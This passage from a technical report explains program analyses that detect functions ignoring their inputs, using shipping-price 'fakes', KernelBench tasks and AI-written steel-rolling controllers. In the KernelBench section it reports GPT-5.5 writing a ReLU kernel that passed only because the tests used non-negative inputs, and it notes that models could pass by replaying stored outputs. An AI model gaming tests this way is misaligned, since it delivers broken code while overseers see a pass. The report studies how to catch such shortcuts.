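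The graph also covers some flows that simpler tools miss. It represents static variables, Java's form of global state, as fields of one global object. For method calls, the analysis can either merge all calls to a method or separate them by where they came from. Merging takes less computation but adds false dependences. If one caller runs `choose(12.50, fee)` and another runs `choose(fee, fee)`, the merged analysis reports that the result may depend on the fee in both places, so it fails to detect that the first caller's output ignores the fee.

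By the soundness theorem, if the graph contains no path from an object to an input value, changing that input leaves the object and everything reachable from it unchanged. For the `fill` method, this proves that the price does not depend on the distance. In the abstract, the theorem is worded as its converse, so that an unchanged output would guarantee that there is no path. The analysis would be exact if the converse held, but variant 2 is a counterexample because its price never changes even though the graph contains an implicit arrow to the weight.

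The theorem covers runs that finish without throwing an exception, in programs with a single thread. It therefore doesn't apply to variant 9 during an outage, when an exception triggers the fallback. The analysis also handles overwriting unevenly. Assigning to a local variable replaces its old dependences, but assigning to a field only adds arrows to the graph:

```java
q.price = 4.00 + 0.50 * weightKg + 0.02 * distanceKm;
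q.price = 12.50;
```

The analysis keeps the arrows from the first line after the second line overwrites the field, so the price still appears to depend on both parameters and the analysis misses the fake. It would find the fake if `q.price` were a local variable. Ghindici and colleagues leave strong update, in which an assignment to a field replaces its old arrows, to future work. They prove their analysis correct but do not measure it on real programs, so it is unknown how often it would miss such fakes in practice.

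## Why does a constant passed through real computation escape these analyses?

Variant 6 returns 12.50 for every parcel, yet the backward slice and both kinds of information-flow analysis find that its result depends on the weight. Cousot reduces the problem to two assignments:

```text
y = x
y = y - x
```

Each line creates a real dependence on `x` when it runs by itself. The first copies `x` into `y`, so changing `x` changes `y`. The second subtracts `x` from `y`, so changing `x` changes the result if the old `y` stays the same. But when the lines run in sequence, the first line has just set `y` to `x`, so the old `y` changes with `x` and the final `y` is always 0.

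A dependence analysis works out the dependences of each statement and then chains them together. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the dependences of two consecutive statements, as sets of pairs in which the second variable depends on the first. For the two statements together, the analysis computes

$$R_1 ; R_2 = \{(a, c) : \text{for some } b,\ (a, b) \in R_1 \text{ and } (b, c) \in R_2\}.$$

Here is variant 6, step by step:

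| Statement | Dependence found | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| `y = weight_kg` | `y` depends on the weight | the weight |
| `y = y - weight_kg` | `y` depends on the old `y` and the weight, so on the weight | 0 |
| `return 12.50 + y` | the quote depends on `y`, so on the weight | 12.50 |

The mistake starts in the second row. Showing that the subtraction gives 0 requires knowing that `y` equals the weight at that point, but the analysis has recorded only that `y` depends on the weight. Cousot's basic analysis omits variables' values by design, as did Denning and Denning's 1977 analysis of information flow.

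### Why dependences cannot cancel

A comparison with calculus gives a more general explanation. A derivative measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. In variant 6, the weight reaches the final `y` through the old `y`, at a rate of 1, and through the subtraction, at a rate of −1. The total derivative is the sum of these rates, $1 + (-1) = 0$. A dependence analysis replaces each rate with a yes or a no and combines the routes with "or". Both routes here are a yes, so the analysis reports that the final `y` depends on the weight.

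Atkey and Perera (2025) develop this comparison into a general theory in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*. In their example, a program totals the orders of a customer who bought three units of a product and then returned all three. At a price of 2, the total is $2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot (-3) = 0$, and it would be 0 at any other price. The derivative with respect to the price is $3 + (-3) = 0$, but the yes-or-no version still reports a dependence because it has no negative dependence to cancel the positive one. They conclude that this over-approximation "is inherent to tracking binary dependence".

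Atkey and Perera describe one way round this, a version of the analysis that records signs instead of just yes or no. Each input gets a plus if increasing it increases the output, a minus if increasing it decreases the output, and a 0 if it has no effect. Where a plus and a minus combine, the analysis records a question mark, because the signs alone don't show which effect is larger. The correct shipping function gets a plus for both parameters. Variant 6 gets a question mark for the weight and a 0 for the distance, so a reviewer would know where to look for a cancellation. Legitimate code can also get a question mark, for example if it charges 0.50 per kilogram and then subtracts a discount of 0.10 per kilogram.

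Computing the actual derivatives doesn't solve the problem, because a derivative describes only one run. As Atkey and Perera point out, the square function has a derivative of zero at zero, although it is not constant. The problem is worse for `is_heavy`. If True counts as 1 and False as 0, its derivative is zero at every weight except 20 kg, where the answer jumps.

### Overwriting and cancelling

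Analyses handle a value much better when a program overwrites it than when it cancels out. Amtoft and Banerjee (2007), in *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis with an Application to Forward Slicing*, discuss a program that copies a secret `h` into a public variable `l` and then replaces it:

```text
l := h
l := 0
```

The program leaks nothing, since `l` is 0 at the end whatever the secret was. As with the overwritten `fee` earlier, a type system that gives each variable one level finds a dependence and rejects the program. Amtoft and Banerjee's logic accepts it because it keeps a list, for each point in the program, of statements such as "`l` is independent of `h`". The first assignment removes that statement from the list and the second restores it.

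Under the assignment rule, `x` is independent of an input `w` after `x := E` if every variable in `E` is independent of `w` and `w` does not affect whether the assignment runs. The expression `0` contains no variables, so the first condition holds. If the second line were `l := l - h`, that condition would fail, because both `l` and `h` depend on the secret at that point. The rule checks only which variables occur in the expression, which is why Mastroeni and Zanardini class the logic as syntactic.

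The following table compares the two programs. The last row combines two analyses in a way explained below.

| Analysis | `l := h; l := 0` | `l := h; l := l - h` |
|---|---|---|
| Type system with one level per variable | dependent | dependent |
| Backward slice | independent | dependent |
| Amtoft and Banerjee's logic | independent | dependent |
| Constant propagation | constant 0 | varying |
| Dependence analysis with linear equalities | independent | independent |

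Amtoft and Banerjee chose not to track values to keep their logic simple. Verification methods that track values often need a theorem prover to work out what stays true throughout a loop. Amtoft and Banerjee's logic has only finitely many possible independences, so it can find the ones that hold in a loop by repeating a simple calculation until the result stops changing.

### Three ways to remove a false dependence

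**Algebraic simplification** rewrites an expression using rules such as $x - x = 0$. Cousot gives a small rule of this kind for dependences, in which a difference depends on nothing if the expressions on both sides of the minus sign are identical. This rule handles `y = x - x`, but in variant 6 the two sides have different names, `y` and `weight_kg`, so the tool first has to replace `y` with its definition to get `weight_kg - weight_kg`.

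**Value numbering** avoids the problem with names. Compilers use it to find repeated calculations. It gives every computed value a number, and two expressions get the same number if they apply the same operation to values with the same numbers. In variant 6 it works like this:

```text
weight_kg        value 1
y = weight_kg    value 1
y - weight_kg    value 1 - value 1, which is 0
12.50 + y        12.50 + 0, which is 12.50
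```

Basic value numbering has trouble when two values are related but not equal. After `y = x + 1`, it gives `y` and `x` different numbers, so it can't detect that `y - x` is always 1.

**Linear equalities** cover this case. In 1976, Michael Karr published an analysis that finds equations such as $y = x + 1$ that hold every time the program reaches a given point. For variant 6, let $w_0$ be the weight that the caller passes in. After the first assignment, the analysis has

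$$\texttt{weight\_kg} = w_0, \qquad y = w_0.$$

After the subtraction, the new value of `y` is $w_0 - w_0 = 0$, so the quote is $12.50 + 0 = 12.50$ whatever the weight.

Cousot proposes running a value analysis alongside the dependence analysis so that each can use the other's results, an arrangement called a reduced product. When the dependence analysis reaches a subtraction, it drops the variables on both sides if the value analysis can prove that the difference is constant. The two analyses stay separate, so developers can swap in a stronger value analysis without redesigning the rest.

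Linear equalities also help with branches. A standard textbook example shows a weakness of constant propagation:

```python
if weight_kg > 20:
    x = 2
    y = 3
else:
    x = 3
    y = 2
return x + y
```

The function always returns 5. Constant propagation finds that `x` may be 2 or 3 and marks it as varying. It does the same for `y`, so it can't determine the sum. The slice contains the weight because the condition depends on it. Karr's analysis does find the constant, because it keeps any equation that holds in both arms of the conditional, including $x + y = 5$.

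Cousot gives another example with a branch on `H`, whose arms both assign `X` to `L`. This is variant 2 with a variable in place of the 12.50. Constant propagation can't help because `X` may hold any value, but the equation $L = X$ holds on both paths, so `L` doesn't depend on `H`.

None of the three methods covers everything that the others do:

| Code | Always gives | Simplification | Value numbering | Linear equalities |
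|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x - x` | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| `y = x`, then `y - x` | 0 | after substitution | yes | yes |
| `y = x + 1`, then `y - x` | 1 | after substitution and reordering | no | yes |
| 2 and 3 in either order, then their sum | 5 | no | no | yes |
| `x * y - x * y` | 0 | yes | yes | no |

Linear equalities fail in the last row because a product of two variables is not linear.

These results assume exact arithmetic. In Python, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0 instead of 1, because a floating-point number of that size cannot represent the extra 1. As with multiplication by zero, this difference matters for a compiler but not for a tool that only warns a reviewer.

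### What Rice's theorem rules out

A tool could keep adding rules like these, but it would never catch every constant function. A perfect checker for constant functions could also tell whether any given program finishes, as we saw with the version of `shipping_quote` that simulates another program for `weight_kg` steps. Rice's theorem extends this result to other properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide which programs have it in every case. Being constant is such a property, since variant 1 is constant and the correct shipping function isn't. Lecture slides from the University of Basel list this case among the theorem's immediate consequences.

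Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. A tool can still be right about a particular function, and it can answer "constant" or "not constant" when it can prove the answer and "unknown" otherwise. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists two practical ways to work within this limit: conservative approximations, such as the over-approximations used throughout these methods, and restricted systems.

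A restricted system limits which programs the tool has to handle. Suppose a function may only add, subtract and multiply by fixed numbers, with no branches or loops. Its result then always has the form

$$a + b \cdot \text{weight} + c \cdot \text{distance},$$

and in exact arithmetic it is constant exactly when $b = c = 0$. A tool can collect the coefficients and give the right answer every time. For the correct function, it gets $b = 0.50$ and $c = 0.02$. For variant 6, it gets $b = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $c = 0$.

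A slice misses variant 6 because slicing ignores values. Rice's theorem does not explain the miss, since variant 6 belongs to a class of functions where the problem is easy. Solvers give exact answers for larger classes of functions, but they need more computation.

### Constant functions in a GPU benchmark

A long calculation can produce a constant even when nobody is trying to hide one. The KernelBench benchmark tests whether AI models can write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation in machine learning. Each task supplies a reference function in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and asks for a faster version that behaves the same. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked the quality of the tasks. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* reports that some of the tasks simplify to a constant, such as `mean(softmax(x))`.

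Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For four numbers, let $S = e^{x_1} + e^{x_2} + e^{x_3} + e^{x_4}$. The share of number $i$ is $e^{x_i} / S$, and the average share is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{e^{x_1}}{S} + \frac{e^{x_2}}{S} + \frac{e^{x_3}}{S} + \frac{e^{x_4}}{S}\right) = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{S}{S} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

For a list of length $n$, the average share is always $1/n$. For example, if the four exponentials are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the shares are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Changing the last exponential from 4 to 14 makes the shares 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. Every share has changed, but the average is 0.25 both times.

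A slice of this function correctly contains every input, because each individual share depends on all of them. The dependence disappears only when the function averages the shares. Tracking linear equalities doesn't help, because softmax uses exponentials and division. Algebraic simplification works if the tool has a rule for adding fractions with the same denominator.

METR's filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks in the benchmark's first three levels, on three grounds:

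- All outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors could hide a wrong answer.
- The outputs varied too little between random seeds, so a model could cheat by storing an earlier output and returning it again.
- The outputs were too uniform along one dimension, which made the task unrealistically easy to speed up.

METR repaired some other tasks, rather than removing them, by varying the weights of the neural network. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's announcement of a revised benchmark, gives the number of removed tasks as 43 and doesn't explain why this differs from METR's 45. METR's figure is more reliable, since METR did the filtering and repeats the number in several places. However, it is not a count of constant functions, because most of the filtering criteria also catch functions that depend on their inputs.

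Later filters show how much the count depends on the criteria. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) removes tasks whose output varies by less than 0.01 across random inputs, along with tasks that fail several other tests. *KernelFoundry* (2026) uses the same selection but calls the test for uniformity along a dimension too strict. Keeping only the tests for a narrow output range, a small overall spread and a weak effect of the inputs would leave 223 tasks.

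*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically for constant functions among the 250 tasks and found three, all of which always output zero. The table lists the operations in these three tasks after the METR example and another that the Stanford lab repaired. Interval analysis, in the last row, tracks each variable's smallest and largest possible values.

| Operations | Why the output is constant | Method that detects it |
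|---|---|---|
| softmax, then average | the shares add up to 1 | simplification with a common denominator |
| average everything, then softmax | a single number's share is always 1 | value numbering, with the rule $v / v = 1$ |
| group normalisation, then average | at its default settings, normalisation has already made the average 0 | simplification |
| take each row's maximum, then subtract the average of that one number | a single number is its own average | simplification, then value numbering |
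| replace positive numbers with 0, then negative ones | only 0 is left | interval analysis |

The fourth row repeats variant 6, since its task subtracts a number from itself. The task then applies GELU, a function common in neural networks, which maps 0 to 0.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised that all three of these tasks always output zero, and it wrote kernels that return zeros directly and run 34 to 235 times faster than the reference. A tool that reported these kernels for ignoring their inputs would be right, but the fault lies in the tasks, because zero is the correct output for every input. Zhang and colleagues therefore excluded the tasks.

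Zhang and colleagues excluded three constant tasks but kept three others that a model can shorten drastically with algebra, because the outputs of those tasks still depend on the inputs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) excludes the same three constant tasks and eight more, including the three that Zhang and colleagues kept, on the grounds that finding the algebraic shortcut mostly determines a model's score.

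### Real dependences that are not the required calculation

Variant 6 and the softmax task escape because an analysis finds a dependence that doesn't exist. The lookup table in variant 7 escapes even though the analysis is right. Its quote does depend on both parameters, so simplification, value numbering and linear equalities have no false dependence to remove.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in KernelBench. One task asks for ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged when it has the same shape as in the tests. The standard tests use only numbers from 0 up to 1, which ReLU doesn't change, so the kernel passed and ran 374 times faster than the reference. For inputs of that shape, the output depends on every number in the input, but the kernel never replaces negative numbers with 0. Running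 it on negated test inputs reveals the error.

A dependence analysis can reveal more if it tracks a property of the result instead of its exact value. Mastroeni and Zanardini call this abstract dependency. An expression depends on a variable with respect to a property, such as the sign of its value or whether that value is even, if changing the variable can change that property. For whole numbers, the value of `2 * w + d` depends on both variables, but whether it is even depends only on `d`. Mastroeni and Zanardini introduced the idea to make slices smaller, since a programmer who cares only about the sign of a result can ignore any statement that doesn't affect the sign.

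For variant 7, a useful property is whether the quote is one of the three prices written in the function (12.50, 11.00 or 10.00). The lookup table always returns one of them, so this property depends on neither parameter. In the correct function, the quote for (5, 300) is one of these prices, but the quotes for (6, 300) and (5, 301) are not, so the property depends on both parameters. A tool can check this by extending constant propagation to track small sets of values instead of single values, if it can model dictionaries. Like an analysis of explicit flows alone, it would also report `is_heavy` and the legitimate price list, so it suits only tasks that call for a formula.

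A stored answer can also look like a formula. Cousot considers a branch that runs only if `x` is 1 and then assigns `x` to `y`. Inside the branch, this assignment is equivalent to `y = 1`, even though it reads the input. Cousot's analysis therefore reports no dependence there, because the condition allows only one value of `x`. Similarly, any calculation in a branch that runs only for the tested parcel (5, 300) produces a single number. After the branch, the result depends on the parcel again, because other parcels take a different path.

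### Dependences that disappear in use

Variant 9's output depends on the weight and distance only while the pricing service works. If the function runs on a machine with no network access, every call to the service fails and the function always returns 12.50. The code is the same with or without network access, so an analysis of the code alone can't determine whether the output will depend on the inputs.

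KernelBench has a simpler version of this problem. METR lists `relu(x-2)` as a typical task that its filters removed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists both this task and `mean(softmax(x))` as insensitive to uniform random inputs. The softmax average is the same for every input. `relu(x-2)` does depend on its input, since it returns 1 when `x` is 3, but if the tests use only numbers from 0 up to 1, it always returns 0 because `x - 2` is always negative.

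Interval analysis can find that the output is constant if it is given the range of inputs. Starting from $0 \le x < 1$, it finds that $-2 \le x - 2 < -1$ and that ReLU turns everything in this range into 0. Without the input range, it can establish only that the result is not negative. Cousot likewise notes that dependence analysis in general becomes more precise when it considers only the states that the program can reach.

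METR also found operations, such as averaging, whose results become nearly constant as the input size grows. The average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. KernelBench accepted answers within 0.01 of the reference, so a kernel that returned 0.5 without reading the input would pass almost every time. METR fixed some of these tasks by varying the spread of the random inputs.

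For variant 9, the missing information is whether the service responds. A tool can run constant propagation twice, once assuming that every external call succeeds and once assuming that they all fail. The first run reports the result as varying. The second reports 12.50, because the only path to a `return` goes through the exception handler. A reviewer then has to decide whether a fixed price is acceptable during an outage. If the handler raised an error instead of returning a number, the second run would find no quote.

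## Can a solver prove that a function is constant, or measure how little it varies?

An SMT solver handles many kinds of algebra together, while simplification, value numbering and linear equalities each handle one. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the theories are rules for numbers, arrays, text and other data. Given a formula with unknowns, the solver finds values that make the formula true, proves that none exist, or returns "unknown". Some "unknown" answers are unavoidable, because Rice's theorem rules out a method that decides, for every function, whether it is constant.

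### Two copies of the same function

A solver works on one formula, but ignoring inputs is a property of pairs of runs. In *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) join a program to a copy of itself in which every variable has a new name. The copies cannot affect each other, so one run of the joined program contains two separate runs of the original, and noninterference can be checked as an ordinary condition at the end of that run. In a longer version with the same title, the same authors (2011) apply the method to parallel programs and to programs with shared data.

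For variant 6, where the weight cancels out, the joined program gives these equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
y_1 &= w_1, & y_1' &= y_1 - w_1, & q_1 &= 12.50 + y_1'\\
y_2 &= w_2, & y_2' &= y_2 - w_2, & q_2 &= 12.50 + y_2'
\end{aligned}
$$

We add the condition $q_1 \neq q_2$ and ask the solver for a solution. Substitution turns the condition into $12.50 \neq 12.50$, so there is none, and the function must be constant. Z3, a widely used solver, can run the query directly on the Python code, because the function's arithmetic also works on Z3's unknowns:

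```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver

def variant_6(weight_kg, distance_km):
    y = weight_kg
    y = y - weight_kg
    return 12.50 + y

w1, d1, w2, d2 = Reals("w1 d1 w2 d2")
query = Solver()
query.add(variant_6(w1, d1) != variant_6(w2, d2))
print(query.check())    # unsat: no such pair exists
```

For the correct function, the last condition becomes

$$4.00 + 0.50\,w_1 + 0.02\,d_1 \;\neq\; 4.00 + 0.50\,w_2 + 0.02\,d_2.$$

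This has many solutions, and the solver returns one as a witness. For example, the parcels (5, 300) and (6, 300) cost 12.50 and 13.00. A reviewer can run the function on both parcels to confirm the difference, but has no such easy check when the solver reports that no pair exists.

Variant 8, with its frozen distance charge, needs one query per parameter. To test the distance, we add the constraint $w_1 = w_2$. The two quotes are then $4.00 + 0.50\,w_1 + 6.00$ and $4.00 + 0.50\,w_2 + 6.00$, which must be equal, so the distance has no effect. To test the weight, we add $d_1 = d_2$ instead, and the solver finds a witness, such as weights of 5 kg and 6 kg.

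The other constant variants need a little translation. The branch in variant 2 becomes an if-then-else expression with 12.50 on both sides, the list in variant 4 becomes an array, and the helper in variant 5 becomes part of the formula. None of the six constant variants then has a witness. A definite answer from the solver is correct if the formula matches the program exactly, though getting it to match is most of the difficulty.

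### Loops, decimals and outside calls

A formula has a fixed length, but a loop can run any number of times. Bounded model checking gets round this by writing out the loop body a chosen number of times, $k$, and checking only runs that fit. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, survey one of the main tools of this kind. The danger for a search for constants is that a dependence may appear only after more than $k$ passes. The following function charges extra from the eleventh 100 km leg onwards:

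```python
def shipping_quote(weight_kg, distance_km):
    fee = 12.50
    legs = 0
    while distance_km > 0:
        distance_km = distance_km - 100
        legs = legs + 1
        if legs > 10:
            fee = fee + 1.00
    return fee
```

With ten copies of the loop body, the solver finds no two parcels with different quotes. With eleven, it finds a parcel going 1,000 km quoted at 12.50 and one going 1,001 km quoted at 13.50. The first result is correct but covers only distances up to 1,000 km.

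A proof that covers any number of passes needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and that every pass preserves. For the earlier loop that computed a real charge and then restored the old quote, the invariant "the quote is 12.50" is enough. Some tools use k-induction, in which they assume a property has held for $k$ passes in a row and try to prove it for the next.

Harder loops can take a lot of work to verify, because people or AI agents have to write the specifications and supporting proof lines. Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, verified an 11-line function from the web framework Django that writes a number in base 36. Proving that it produces the right digits in the verifier Dafny took 2 lines of specification, 7 lines of hints inside the function and 27 lines of supporting definitions and lemmas.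 A second proof in Lean took 106 supporting lines.

The order in which the two copies of a loop run also matters. Suppose a loop adds 0.02 to the fee for every kilometre, and we want to know whether the weight affects the result. Both copies get the same distance. If they alternate, one pass at a time, the invariant is that the two fees are equal. If the first copy finishes before the second starts, the proof needs an exact formula for the first fee, and the tool may be unable to express one for a more complicated loop. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) describes an algorithm that chooses the order during the proof. Terauchi and Aiken had run into this difficulty in 2005. In a passage quoted in *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), they report that existing automatic tools could not verify many realistic self-composed programs efficiently, or at all.

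Alternating between the steps of two copies of a function is harder when the function is recursive. If `shipping_quote` calls itself with a distance 100 km shorter, each copy has its own stack of unfinished calls. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that running two such copies in parallel amounts to a machine with two stacks, which an ordinary recursive program cannot represent.

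Decimal numbers are expensive because an exact formula has to include the rounding in every floating-point operation. The Python verifier described in ETH Zurich's *Nagini* offers three choices:

- By default, it treats each operation as an unknown function, so it can prove almost nothing about the result. It could not establish that `y - weight_kg` is zero in variant 6.
- It can treat the numbers as real numbers. This ignores rounding but is enough to prove variant 6 constant.
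- It can model 32-bit floating-point numbers exactly, but verification then usually takes very long or never finishes. Python's own decimals have 64 bits, so even this model doesn't match them.

For prices, whole cents avoid the problem. If weights and distances are whole numbers, the correct quote is $400 + 50w + 2d$ cents.

External calls need a model, and a careless one produces false witnesses. Consider a fake that adds the day's fuel surcharge to a fixed price:

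```python
return 12.50 + fuel_service.surcharge_today()
```

On any given day, every parcel gets the same quote. But if the model gives each copy its own surcharge, the solver can return two identical parcels with different quotes. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) discusses the same effect in a program that adds a random number to a secret, where two runs with the same inputs can end differently. Giving both copies the same surcharge fixes the problem here. For variant 9, the model should contain one unknown pricing function, shared by both copies, and a switch for whether the service is up. The solver finds a witness when the switch is on and proves that the quote is constant when the switch is off.

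### What current tools can do

For Python, the easiest tool to try is CrossHair, which uses a solver to search for inputs on which two functions behave differently. CrossHair's *The Details* documents this command, `diffbehavior`. It has no option for comparing a function with itself, but two wrappers are enough:

```python
def first_run(w1: int, d1: int, w2: int, d2: int) -> float:
    return shipping_quote(w1, d1)

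def second_run(w1: int, d1: int, w2: int, d2: int) -> float:
    return shipping_quote(w2, d2)
```

Any difference that CrossHair finds between the wrappers is a pair of parcels with different quotes. Passing `d1` to both calls would test the weight alone. But CrossHair doesn't guarantee that there is no difference when it finds none, so the command can show that a function isn't constant but can't prove that it is. The tool also executes the code and is best suited to small, deterministic pieces of logic. According to its release notes, CrossHair has again allowed functions that it invents as test inputs to return different values for the same arguments since version 0.0.96. If the code takes the pricing function as an argument, this could produce the same false witness as the fuel surcharge.

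Other Python tools aim for proofs. Nagini's `--sif=true` option verifies noninterference for sequential programs with type annotations. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) presents the first bounded model checker for Python, which also relies on type annotations. The checker found a real problem in the Ethereum blockchain's specification.

Lwin's VeriPy compares an old version of a function with a new one, rather than two copies of the same function. It tries to prove that the new version accepts every input the old one did and returns the same result. If the old shipping function was correct, this kind of comparison can expose even the lookup table in variant 7, for example at (6, 300), where the quotes are 13.00 and 10.00. VeriPy rejects code it cannot model, and each outside dependency needs an explicit model. In Lwin's ten comparisons of functions from real projects,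 VeriPy proved four pairs equivalent, but in two of those the selected code had not changed. The other six comparisons included a real difference, an inconclusive attempt and functions that VeriPy did not support.

C has the most mature tools. A reviewer writes a short test program that calls the function on two arbitrary inputs and asserts that the results are equal. The bounded model checkers CBMC, ESBMC and CPAchecker can then search for a violation. Dantas and colleagues list k-induction for ESBMC and CPAchecker but not for CBMC.

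*A Hybrid Approach for Proving Noninterference of Java Programs*, by Küsters, Truderung and colleagues, proposes combining automatic tools, which over-approximate flows, with theorem provers, which are precise but may need a person's help. For a doctoral thesis, Balliu built a tool that verifies noninterference for Java programs by symbolic execution and SMT solving.

### Counting the possible quotes

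The lookup table in variant 7 passes the two-copy query, as the correct function does, because its quote depends on both parameters. But the table can return only three different quotes, so its output varies less than the correct function's.

Quantitative information flow turns this into a number. Suppose someone sees a quote and tries to work out which parcel it was for. If a deterministic function has $k$ possible results, its result reveals at most

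$$\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

about the input, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A constant function has $k = 1$ and reveals 0 bits. The lookup table has $k = 3$ and reveals at most 1.6.

The correct function's quote, measured in steps of 0.02, is $200 + 25w + d$. For whole weights $w$ from 1 to 50 kg and whole distances $d$ from 1 to 1,000 km, $25w + d$ takes every whole value from 26 to 2,250. This gives 2,225 different quotes, or about 11.1 bits.

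A solver can check such a count with more copies of the function. To test whether variant 7 can return more than three different quotes, we make four copies and require all four results to differ. These constraints have no solution for variant 7 but many for the correct function. Assaf and colleagues note that checking the count against any fixed limit takes only a fixed number of runs. Finding the count without a preset limit is harder, and they derive a static analysis that bounds it instead.

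This suggests a test for input-keyed lookups. A table with one entry for each of $n$ tests, plus a default, returns at most $n + 1$ different values. If the solver proves that a function cannot return $n + 2$ different values, the function has no more possible outputs than such a table could have. Like the earlier check for a small set of stored prices, this test suits only tasks that call for a formula.

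A high count of distinct outputs doesn't show that a function is correct. A function that returns `1000 * weight_kg + distance_km` gives a different price for each of the 50,000 parcels, or 15.6 bits, but nearly all of these prices are absurd.

The total can also hide a parameter that barely matters. Suppose a fake replaces the weight charge with 1.00 for odd weights and nothing for even ones:

```python
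return 4.00 + weight_kg % 2 + 0.02 * distance_km
```

This function can return 1,050 different quotes, or 10.0 bits, close to the correct function's 11.1 bits. But at any given distance, changing the weight can produce only two of them.

### How much each parameter matters

Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (2024), therefore measure each input separately. They build on Urban and Müller's work on unused inputs and propose two measures. "Outcomes" is the largest number of different results that changing one input can produce while the others stay fixed. "Range" is the largest gap between the highest and lowest of those results. For the weight, they are

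$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Outcomes}_w &= \max_d \big|\{f(w, d) : w \text{ varies}\}\big|\\
\text{Range}_w &= \max_d \big(\max_w f(w,d) - \min_w f(w,d)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The measures can rank inputs differently. In the correct shipping function, the distance has more outcomes (1,000 against 50), but the weight has the larger range (24.50 against 19.98). For the lookup table, both parameters have 2 outcomes and a range of 2.50.

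| Function | Parameters with a witness | Different quotes | Bits, at most | Outcomes, weight | Outcomes, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | both | 2,225 | 11.1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Variants 1 to 6 | neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variant 7, table of tested inputs | both | 3 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Variant 8, frozen distance | weight | 50 | 5.6 | 50 | 1 |
| Variant 9, service up | both | 2,225 | 11.1 | 50 | 1,000 |
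| Variant 9, service down | neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Running a function on every input to get these numbers is often impossible, so Mazzucato and colleagues estimate them from the code. The user divides the possible results into buckets. The analysis works backwards from each bucket to the inputs that could lead to it, removes any restriction on the input of interest, and checks which of the remaining conditions overlap.

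For variant 8, with buckets 5.00 wide starting at 10.00, the first bucket requires a weight below 10 kg, the second a weight from 10 kg to just under 20 kg, and so on up to the sixth, which contains only the 50 kg quote of 35.00. None of these conditions involves the distance, so they still don't overlap when the distance is removed, and the distance gets a score of 1. Removing the weight leaves six conditions that every distance satisfies, so all six overlap and the weight gets a score of 6.

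The result is an upper bound on the number of buckets that one input can reach, so a low score is reliable, but a high score may come from imprecision. As with the other over-approximations, a search can miss ignored inputs but does not raise false alarms. A score of 1 shows only that the quote stays within one bucket. With buckets 5.00 wide, a price that moved between 12.00 and 13.00 would also score 1.

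Mazzucato and colleagues tried a prototype on a handful of small programs:

- One reconstructs part of the calculation in "Growth in a Time of Debt", which averages each country's growth rates and then averages the countries. Norway had only one observation in the relevant group, so that single number had the largest impact, with a score of 10. Each Portuguese figure scored 5, each American one 3 and each British one 2. Portugal and the United States both have three observations and enter the formula in the same way, so their scores should match. The numbers are probably better read as a rough ranking.
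- Another splits the cost of a holiday between friends, using code that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated in a demonstration. The flight cost scored 17, the cost of the accommodation 10 and the number of friends 9, which fits, since the friends share only the accommodation. The code also contains a fixed exchange rate of 0.92. The analysis doesn't question it because the rate is not an input, although a real travel calculator should look it up.
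- A landing alarm rates the danger of an aircraft's approach from its angle and speed. With angles from −4 to 4, the analysis gave both inputs the same score, because it could not represent a danger that rises on both sides of zero. Splitting the angles at zero fixed this and gave the angle 3 and the speed 2.

The backward analysis was too imprecise to give a useful answer for one program with a loop. These examples show that the measures can work, but not how well they would work on ordinary software.

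### An audit of 174 steel-rolling controllers

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used several of these methods together on AI-written code in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. The code was for controlling hot steel rolling, in which a mill thins a heated slab over a series of passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's height, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers as short Python functions, tested them in a simulator and revised them. The best one scored 55.5 on the search scenarios, against 41.0 for a simple controller written by hand.

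The researchers then audited 174 controllers in five layers. The first applies 29 checks to the syntax tree, including some for controllers that ignore the slab's thickness or return constant outputs. The second uses interval analysis to bound the outputs. The third lists 11 requirements that a controller should meet, and the fourth uses Z3 to try to prove that the controller meets them for all valid inputs. The fifth runs the controller on 200 random inputs and 7 edge cases.

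Three of the requirements concern responsiveness. The height reduction must vary with thickness, the waiting time with temperature or grain size (the size of the crystals in the steel), and the rolling speed with force or temperature. The first requires semantic dependence, meaning that some change in thickness must change the reduction. Siboni and colleagues call a controller that fails this requirement "degenerate".

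| Requirement | Proved by Z3 | Refuted by Z3 | Left to tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three safety limits on height reduction | 174 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
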